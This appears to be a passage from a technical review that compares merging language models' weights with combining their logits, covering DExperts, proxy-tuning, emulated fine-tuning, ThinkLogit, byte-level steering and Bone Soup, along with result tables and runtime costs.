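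If a user weights the three rewards by 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the correct logits have the same values. Combining the models' logits produces exactly these values. But each logit is a product of two factors, and averaging the models' weights shrinks both, so the logits become 0, 1/9 and 4/9.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined logits (the ideal) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
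| Averaged weights | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

No other average works either. The coefficients of an average must add up to 1. The merged logits are the squares of the coefficients, and for those squares to differ by the right amounts, the coefficients would have to add up to at least 1.39.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are among language models or how much reward is lost in them. In this example, the probabilities are off by at most about 4 percentage points. The example is also as far from the linear regime as a network can get. If the reference model is the same network with all its weights at zero, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the logits, because each logit is a product of two weights that start at zero. The example also depends on the rule that coefficients must sum to one, since coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82 would produce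 the ideal model.

### The 12.8 percent gain

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations with an assistant. They trained three copies of it by reinforcement learning for 100 batches each, one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. They scored responses to 2,000 prompts with the same reward models used in training. The table gives the scores for the three copies and for the two equal mixtures of them.

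| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Combined logits | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues report that combining logits improved the overall reward by 12.8 percent, from 0.39 to 0.44. This gain looks less impressive beside the other rows, because picking one of the three copies at random would give 0.41 on average, and the humour model alone beats both mixtures. The three rewards also have no common unit, so rescaling one would change the percentage.

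Combining logits scored higher than averaging model weights at seven of the ten user preference weightings tested. At the three where averaging scored higher, the user gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. At all ten, averaging gave more helpful, less harmless and less humorous responses, as if the helpful model had more influence than its assigned share.

Some of the gap may therefore arise because the same coefficient has a different effect in each method. Shi and colleagues point out that the best merging coefficients need not equal the user's preferences. But choosing other coefficients would not remove the whole gap. Averaging the model weights equally gives a helpfulness score of 0.49, the same as combining logits with coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. At these settings, combining logits scores 0.45 points higher on humour and 0.12 lower on harmlessness.

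Shi and colleagues also found that combining logits clearly outperformed averaging weights for each pair of the three rewards. For harmlessness and humour, neither method matched a model retrained for the blend of the two.

An experiment on Mistral 7B gives better evidence that the two methods produce different text. Shi and colleagues trained three copies with DPO, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and stopped training early, after three epochs. They combined the copies in equal shares by each method, and a reward model scored the answers to 200 prompts on five qualities. The average score was 59.52 for combined logits, 57.78 for averaged weights and 58.95 for the best single copy. When they replaced the KL penalty with each of three other divergence measures, the combined logits stayed ahead by 1.6 to 4.7 points.

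Verbosity contributed most to the gap. The three copies scored between 44.4 and 44.9 on it, while combining their logits gave 45.6 and averaging their weights gave only 41.9. Curvature could make a merged model terser than every model that went into it. The three task vectors partly cancel where they disagree, so the merged model stays closer to the starting point. Effects that grow with the square of the distance from that point then shrink the most. A shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, so the ratings are better evidence of whether the methods agree than of which is better.

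### Where merged weights broke down

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues went beyond averaging and allowed negative coefficients. They used two copies of Alpaca 7B, one trained with DPO on human preferences for better answers and the other on preferences for safer ones. They gave the helpful copy a coefficient from 1 to 5 and the safe copy one from 0 to −4, so that the two always summed to one. This is equivalent to steering with only an anti-expert, where the helpful copy is the base model, the safe copy is the anti-expert and α runs from 0 to 4.

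| Coefficients | α | Helpfulness, combined logits | Harmlessness, combined logits | Sample of merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 7.28 | −8.26 | (same as the helpful copy) |
| 2 and −1 | 1 | 7.45 | −11.96 | readable |
| 3 and −2 | 2 | 8.59 | −13.47 | one word repeated |
| 4 and −3 | 3 | 8.68 | −13.78 | one word repeated |
| 5 and −4 | 4 | 7.49 | −14.88 | one word repeated |

Combining logits made the answers steadily more harmful as the coefficients grew in size, as intended. At coefficients of 5 and −4 the answers were still readable, but they contained misspellings and strange phrases, and helpfulness had begun to fall. The model with merged weights produced normal English at 2 and −1, but from 3 and −2 onward it repeated a single word.

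No other comparison shows such a sharp difference, but the evidence for it is thin. Shi and colleagues state that merged weights fail to give meaningful answers in this setting, but they illustrate this with only one prompt, a request for help with arson, and give scores only for the combined logits. The point of collapse is at least plausible, because under the second-order formula for an anti-expert alone, the gap is three times as large at α = 2 as at α = 1, and ten times as large at α = 4. Once a model only repeats one word, though, higher-order terms dominate and the formula no longer applies.

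### A rerun, and better models to merge

Xie and colleagues reran rewarded soups and MOD in 2025 as baselines for a new method. They again used Llama 2 7B and the same assistant conversations, and also had the model summarise Reddit posts. To compare methods, they plotted the scores of 11 mixtures on two rewards and measured the hypervolume, where larger is better. With two rewards, the hypervolume is the area made up of all points that at least one mixture matches or beats on both.

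| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Combined logits | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Here the two older methods are within 3 percent of each other, and averaged weights lead on one pair. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear lead for logits on the same base model and conversations. Differences between the two research groups' training runs may affect the results as much as the choice of method does. Xie and colleagues did find that averaged weights followed changes in the user's preferences less reliably on the first pair, with a controllability score of 0.84 compared with 1.00.

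Bone Soup also merges weights, but it merges models trained on blends of the rewards instead of models trained on one reward each. Xie and colleagues explain why with a toy model that has two weights, $x$ and $y$. One reward is highest at (1, 1). The other is highest at (3, −1) and is four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first. For a user who values both rewards equally, averaging these two points gives (2, 0). The value of $x$ is right because both rewards are equally sensitive to it, but the best value of $y$ is −0.6. Training one model on a 60–40 blend of the rewards and another on a 40–60 blend, then averaging their weights, gives (2, −0.58), which is close to the best point.

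The toy model also shows a disadvantage at the extremes. A user who wants only the first reward now needs coefficients of 3 and −2 on the two blended models, and the result is (1, 0.06) instead of (1, 1). Ordinary rewarded soups would return the model trained for that reward.

These large coefficients did not ruin the real models. For the Reddit summaries, Xie and colleagues tried blends of 60–40, 70–30 and 80–20 and kept the best. Depending on which blend was kept, the coefficients at the extremes were between 1.33 and −0.33 (for 80–20) and 3 and −2 (for 60–40), and the hypervolume was still almost twice that of the other methods. Models trained on similar blends probably end up close together, so a large coefficient would multiply only a small difference. Part of the improvement comes from a separate step in Bone Soup, which moves each merged model a further 10 to 50 percent away from the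 starting weights.

On these tasks, then, the choice of what to train the models for mattered more than whether to add their logits or their weights.

### Similar accuracy from different logits

The comparisons so far all concern text and judge the methods by scores. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, compared the logits themselves, but for image classifiers. They took ResNet-20, a small image network, made it 16 times as wide as usual, and trained 100 copies from different random weights to sort tiny photographs into ten classes. They grouped the copies into 50 pairs and reordered the units of one network in each pair to match the other, so that their weights could be mixed sensibly.

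Mixing a tenth of one network's weights into the other raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, a small peak that moving the same distance in a random direction did not produce. Close to either original network, mixing weights and mixing logits produced similar accuracy curves.

The two methods produced those curves with quite different logits. For each image, Kiss and colleagues measured the angle between the change in logits from mixing weights and the change from mixing logits. The angle was large for small steps; it would be zero if the methods agreed. A small step in the weights moves the logits along their first-order response, whereas mixing logits always moves them straight toward the other network's logits. The large angle therefore means that these two directions differ, so the networks are far from linear over the distance between them.

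Matching averages could hide this kind of disagreement in the GPT-2 experiment. The disagreement may be absent there, though, because two light fine-tunings of one model are much closer together than two networks trained from different random initializations.

Kiss and colleagues then combined the two operations by mixing the weights of two networks, A and B, and averaging the resulting model's logits with those of B. They chose the proportions using one part of the test images and measured accuracy on the rest.

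| Method | Accuracy after 60 epochs (%) | Accuracy after 250 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network A alone | 89.97 | 94.95 |
| Mixed weights | 91.27 | 95.16 |
| Mixed logits | 92.37 | 95.79 |
| Mixed weights, then mixed logits | 92.61 | 95.85 |

Mixing weights gave about half the benefit of mixing logits in the half-trained networks and a quarter of it in the fully trained ones. Using both was best at each stage, but after full training it beat mixing logits alone by only 0.06 points. A small advantage is unsurprising, because using both includes mixing logits alone as a special case and adds one more proportion to tune.

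### Tuning distance and coefficient size

The comparisons can be set side by side according to how the models came about and how large the coefficients were.

| Models | Training | Coefficients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1,000 steps on reviews, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | α from 0 to 1 | Nearly the same |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | λ from 0 to 2 | Logits better |
| Llama 2 7B (Shi and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning, 100 batches | 0 to 1 | Logits usually better |
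| Llama 2 7B (Xie and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 0 to 1 | Nearly the same |
| Alpaca 7B | DPO | up to 5 and −4 | Merged weights collapse |
| ResNet-20 | Separate random starts | 0 to 1 | Logits better |

The evidence for coefficient size is stronger. In the Alpaca experiment, only the coefficients changed, and a single step in their values took the merged model from readable text to repeating one word. Bone Soup shows that there is no fixed limit on the coefficient. The distance between the merged weights and the trained ones depends on the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the models, so a coefficient of 3 is harmless if that difference is small enough.

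The pattern for tuning distance is weaker. As expected, the lightest fine-tuning gave the closest match, and the networks that started from different weights gave clearly different logits. But the model, task and measure changed between studies along with the distance, and the results in the two Llama 2 rows differ although their training was similar. Wortsman and colleagues isolated the learning rate and found that lower rates brought the methods closer, but they were averaging image classifiers.

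Rofin and colleagues ran the only study in the table that used the three-model arrangement of DExperts, and the match they report holds only up to α = 1.

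## What can each method do that the other cannot, and at what cost?

Combining weights requires each weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other, so a model with 7 billion weights cannot be added to one with 70 billion. Combining outputs requires only a shared vocabulary, so a small expert and anti-expert can steer a large base model, even when the large model's owner keeps its weights private. But this method has to run several models for every token, while a merged model takes no more compute to run than the original.

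### Tuning a large model with a small pair

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) avoids fine-tuning large models by using smaller models to steer them. In proxy-tuning, the expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, and the base model is a large untuned one. The formula is the DExperts rule with α = 1 and no truncation step.

The main experiment used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 as base models and as Chat models tuned to follow instructions. The 7B Chat model was the expert and the 7B base model the anti-expert. The models could read each prompt in different formats. The expert received it in the chat format it was trained on, while the anti-expert and the model being steered received it plain. The table shows the results for the 70B model, in percent. The first row is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

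| Test | 7B Chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM), accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA), multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

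On average, steering closed 88 percent of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the 70B Chat model. The results ranged from 53 percent on GSM to more than 100 percent on the open TruthfulQA questions. The average overstates the large model's contribution, since the 7B Chat model alone closes about 76 percent of the same gap, because an untuned model hardly answers questions at all. The first column of the table is a better baseline for what the 70B model adds, and the gains over it are between 3 and 9 points wherever the small expert left room to improve.

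The steered model's open-ended answers on TruthfulQA were almost as informative as 70B Chat's and more often true (92.3 percent compared with 85.8 percent). One possible reason is that changing a model's weights damages some of its knowledge, while steering its outputs leaves the weights unchanged.

Proxy-tuning did worse on programming. The expert was CodeLlama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

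| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code expert alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B steered | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B tuned directly | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B steered | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B tuned directly | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Steering improved the untuned large models, but in three of the four comparisons they still did worse than the small expert alone. The formula can be read as the code expert plus the difference between a large and a small general-purpose model. The paper suggests that this difference stops helping once a model has specialised. Size does help when the large model is itself trained on the code, as the directly tuned models show. Proxy-tuning misses anything a large model would learn from that training that a small one would not.

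With experts trained for a single task, steering worked better. On GSM, an expert fine-tuned on its training problems scored 40.6 percent, the 70B model it steered scored 53.9, and a directly tuned 70B model scored 67.9. On trivia questions, the corresponding scores were 55.8, 62.7 and 63.1.

The worked solutions in the GSM training set put four hash signs before the final answer, and only the expert was trained on this format. More than 99.7 percent of the steered models' answers followed it. The truncation that DExperts applies first might have kept the hash signs from ever appearing, because the base model gives them so little probability. Omitting truncation therefore lets an expert introduce a new format, but it also removes the protection against unreliable ratios between tiny probabilities.

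### What the small models pass on

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the same formula from the implicit reward and called it emulated fine-tuning. They used it to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. Up-scaling, like proxy-tuning, adds a small model's tuning to a large base model, while down-scaling adds a large model's tuning to a small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use outside this experiment, since anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model.

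Experiments tested up-scaling and down-scaling on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using models with 7 billion to 180 billion weights. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 prompts from each of two collections, checking for factual errors and whether a critical user would be satisfied. Up-scaling closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. Down-scaling did more for helpfulness. The small pair therefore seems to determine how the model responds to a request, while the facts come mostly from the large base model.

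GPT-4 is an imperfect fact-checker. It agreed with crowdworkers about whether an answer contained any error on only 61 percent of 100 answers. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and agreed with GPT-4 in 77 percent of those 30.

Measurements from proxy-tuning are consistent with this. Steering changed the most probable token at only 14 to 25 percent of positions, depending on the test. In worked math problems, it raised the probability of the chosen tokens by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct.

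Mitchell and colleagues also tried a milder safeguard than truncation. They ignored the ratio for tokens outside the small tuned model's top-p set but left those tokens available. This made little difference. Answers averaged 0.300 errors without the safeguard, 0.289 with $p$ = 0.95, and 0.352 with $p$ = 0.9.

### Passing on long reasoning

Solving a hard problem may take thousands of tokens, while a change in tone or format can appear within a few. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small model can make a larger one reason at length, including checking its work and starting again after a mistake. The method, ThinkLogit, is proxy-tuning with a reasoning model as the expert. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 Alibaba model that had not been trained to reason this way. The expert was a model with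 1.5 billion weights trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the anti-expert was the same model before that training.

| Model | Average accuracy on six tests (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.5B expert alone | 33.1 |
| 32B base model alone | 35.0 |
| ThinkLogit | 42.5 |
| ThinkLogit, expert trained further with DPO | 43.5 |
| 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 51.7 |
| 32B model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 60.2 |

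The tests covered competition mathematics, science and programming. ThinkLogit improved on the base model by 21.5 percent in relative terms and beat both the base model and the expert on every test. It closed 45 percent of the gap to the first fine-tuned 32B model and 30 percent of the gap to the second.

The further DPO training used pairs of answers in which one model was right and the other wrong, so that the expert learned when to correct the large model and when not to. All the pairs came from mathematics. The average improvement rose to 24.2 percent, but the programming score dropped from 54.1 to 52.4.

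Longer output alone does not explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the large model's output by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model often repeated itself, and its accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit.

The gains were much smaller when the large model could already reason. Zhang and colleagues steered the stronger of the two fine-tuned 32B models with a 1.5B expert trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 47.5 percent on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 35.0 to 37.9 percent on the 2025 problems. Each year has 30 problems and the model attempted each one eight times, so the gains were 4 and 7 more correct answers out of 240. Developers now routinely train their large models to reason, so this case is closer to current practice.

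### Models with different vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues worked around the need for a shared vocabulary by matching each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other model's vocabulary. Their Qwen expert raised the scores of large models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG on a mathematics test by up to 25.9 percentage points. The matching is approximate because different vocabularies split the same word differently.

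*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement by having every model predict the next byte instead of the next token, so that all models use the same 256 possible bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes up one.

Converting token probabilities into byte probabilities requires care when the text ends partway through a token. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". Splitting this into tokens and computing the model's next-token probabilities gives "ld" too low a probability, because " world" is a single token in the training text and " wor" is almost never followed by a separate "ld". The small model OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 here, although it gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello".

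Hayase and colleagues instead list every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, allowing the last token to run past its end. They then add up the probabilities of the sequences that share a next byte. For example, if the text so far were " wor", " world" had probability 0.03, " worry" had 0.01 and no other sequence fitted, the next byte would be "l" with probability 0.75 and "r" with probability 0.25. The list stays short because only the last few bytes can be split in more than one way. The method works for tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, which most current ones do.

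Hayase and colleagues used this conversion to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, which has a different vocabulary.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned (%) | OLMo 2 1B expert alone (%) | Llama 3.1 8B steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

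On mathematics and general knowledge, the steered model did far better than both the untuned model and the expert. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the expert, which fits the finding that a small expert and anti-expert pair transfers its way of responding to the model it steers.

Generating by bytes is slow, because the models must take a step for each character and an average English token has about 4.5 characters. Renormalising the combination after every byte instead of every token also changes the result slightly, so the same models and α may give a piece of text a different probability.

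### Models behind an interface

Output-space combination needs only the base model's probabilities, and sometimes only a few of them. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they applied DExperts to those tokens and ignored the rest. They could reuse their expert and anti-expert because GPT-3 shared GPT-2's vocabulary. The 100-token limit resembles the truncation that DExperts applies anyway. DExperts reduced toxicity about as well on GPT-3 as on GPT-2.

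By the time of *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, the interface to GPT-3.5 returned only the five most likely tokens. Five may be enough when the next word is nearly certain, but when it is not, a top-p set can contain hundreds. The interface also began a new reply with each request, so users could not add a chosen token and ask for the next one, which limited steering to a single token.

The paper therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the only tokens that matter are A, B, C and D. The 3,531 questions were about news from 2022 and 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The expert was Llama 2 7B after further training on news articles. Steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, or about 80 more correct answers. The expert alone scored 37.2 percent, so a weaker model improved a stronger one. The test favored steering, however, because the training articles came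 from searches for the test questions.

Zhang and colleagues point to another route, though they did not try it. In 2025, OpenAI's interface had a setting, logit_bias, that raised or lowered the probabilities of chosen tokens. A user could run the expert and anti-expert on their own computer and send the difference between their logits as the bias, without seeing the base model's logits. But the bias has to change at every token, so each token would need its own request, and the interface would have to let a reply continue from where it stopped.

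### Running time and memory

DExperts takes two to three times as long to generate text as its base model alone, and it keeps the expert and anti-expert in memory throughout. It needs less extra time and memory when these two models are much smaller than the base model. The table lists published timings, converted to milliseconds per token.

| Models | Large model alone | Combined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
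| Llama 2 13B with a 7B pair | 32 | 81 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B with a 7B pair | 109 | 172 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B pair | 99 | 132 | 1.3 |

The first two rows come from *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and the third from Zhang and colleagues. In each case, the software ran the three models one after another. In a pilot test, running them at the same time on three processors instead of one brought proxy-tuning close to the speed of a single model. Adding a 7B pair to a 70B model increases the number of weights in memory by 20 percent. The 1.5B pair fit on the two processors that already held the 32B model.

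Mitchell and colleagues used another method, speculative decoding, to reduce the time. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the other two models then check them all in one pass. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that the combination would not have chosen. This works well because the small tuned model and the full combination agree on most tokens. For Llama 2 70B with a 7B pair, speculative decoding raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the text. The 70B model alone produced 9.3 tokens per second, though speculative decoding could speed that up too.

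Combining outputs requires running two more models at every token for each additional attribute that has its own expert and anti-expert. A merged model runs as a single model, whether it combines three sets of weights or thirty.

### Changing the strength

Output-space combination can change α at any token and for each user, because α is applied only when the software adds up the logits. This is useful because the best value depends on what the user wants. When *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* raised α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, the answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. Above 0.4, the model declined to answer more often. Mitchell and colleagues could similarly mix a helpful expert and a harmless expert in any proportion without retraining, and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly.

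Combining weights requires a new merge for each new α. If the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's weights is already in memory, a merge takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, roughly the same amount of arithmetic as generating one token.

Sharing the model is the harder problem. A server usually answers many users at once with one copy of the weights, so two users with different values of α would need two copies. Changing α in the middle of a text is also difficult, because a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. After a new merge, those results come from the old weights, so the server must either recompute them or continue with results that don't match the new weights.

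### Attempts to have both

Zhu and colleagues make the strength adjustable within one model. They add a copy of the model's first layer in front of the original and train the copy. λ then mixes the logits computed with and without the added layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained only 2 percent of the weights, yet at λ = 1 the model did nearly as well on Arena-Hard as one trained with DPO on all its weights, with a win rate of 24.4 percent compared with 26.2 percent.

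This design saves memory but not much computation. The input still passes through all the shared layers twice, and the model has to store intermediate results for both passes.

Adjusting λ also repaired one side effect of strong steering, which had made Qwen2.5 7B worse at answering follow-up questions. When Zhu and colleagues used λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, the score rose from 5.58 to 7.71 out of 10. A merged model would have to switch weights mid-conversation to do this.

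Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine both weights and outputs in *Merge and Guide*. They first use their earlier method, Bone Soup, to merge models into a base model suited to the user's preferences. A second model, the guide, then adjusts the base model's logits at every token. Using a separate guide for each goal would mean running another model for every goal added, so they merge the guides too.

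They tried two kinds of guide. An implicit guide is the implicit reward of a reward-trained model, so using it means applying the DExperts rule with the reference model as the anti-expert. An explicit guide is a model trained to predict, for each possible next token, the reward that the finished response will receive. Training one took about 22 hours of processor time. The table gives the hypervolume for three pairs of goals (higher is better).

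| Guide | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bone Soup only) | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| Implicit, separate | 7.12 | 9.65 | 2.64 |
| Implicit, merged | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |
| Explicit, separate | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| Explicit, merged | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |

Merging the guides nearly halved the running time. With two goals and models of equal size, merging means running three models per token instead of five for implicit guides, and two instead of three for explicit ones. The implicit guides lost no performance. The explicit guides lost 1.9 percent on the first pair of goals, the figure that Xie and colleagues emphasise, but 7.9 percent on the second. On summaries, the merged explicit guide did worse than no guide.

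The combined system can change the guidance strength at any token, but it has to merge both the base model and the guide again if the user's preferences change.

A developer who needs only one setting can give up the adjustable strength and train a single model to imitate the combination. Zhu and colleagues did this by distillation. They chose a value of λ and trained a model to minimise, at each token,

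$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\lambda z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Using the finished student requires running only one model. Unlike a merged model, the student does not depend on the linear regime, because training adjusts its weights until its outputs match the steered outputs. The students' win rates on Arena-Hard changed with λ, so imitation preserved at least part of the effect of steering. But each value of λ requires its own training run, and the developer must have access to the student's weights.

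The other option is to retrain the reference model with the KL penalty that corresponds to the chosen λ. This avoids the error of the token-by-token rule, which a distilled student would copy. Mixing logits first is still useful, because it takes little compute to try many strengths and choose one for the full training run.
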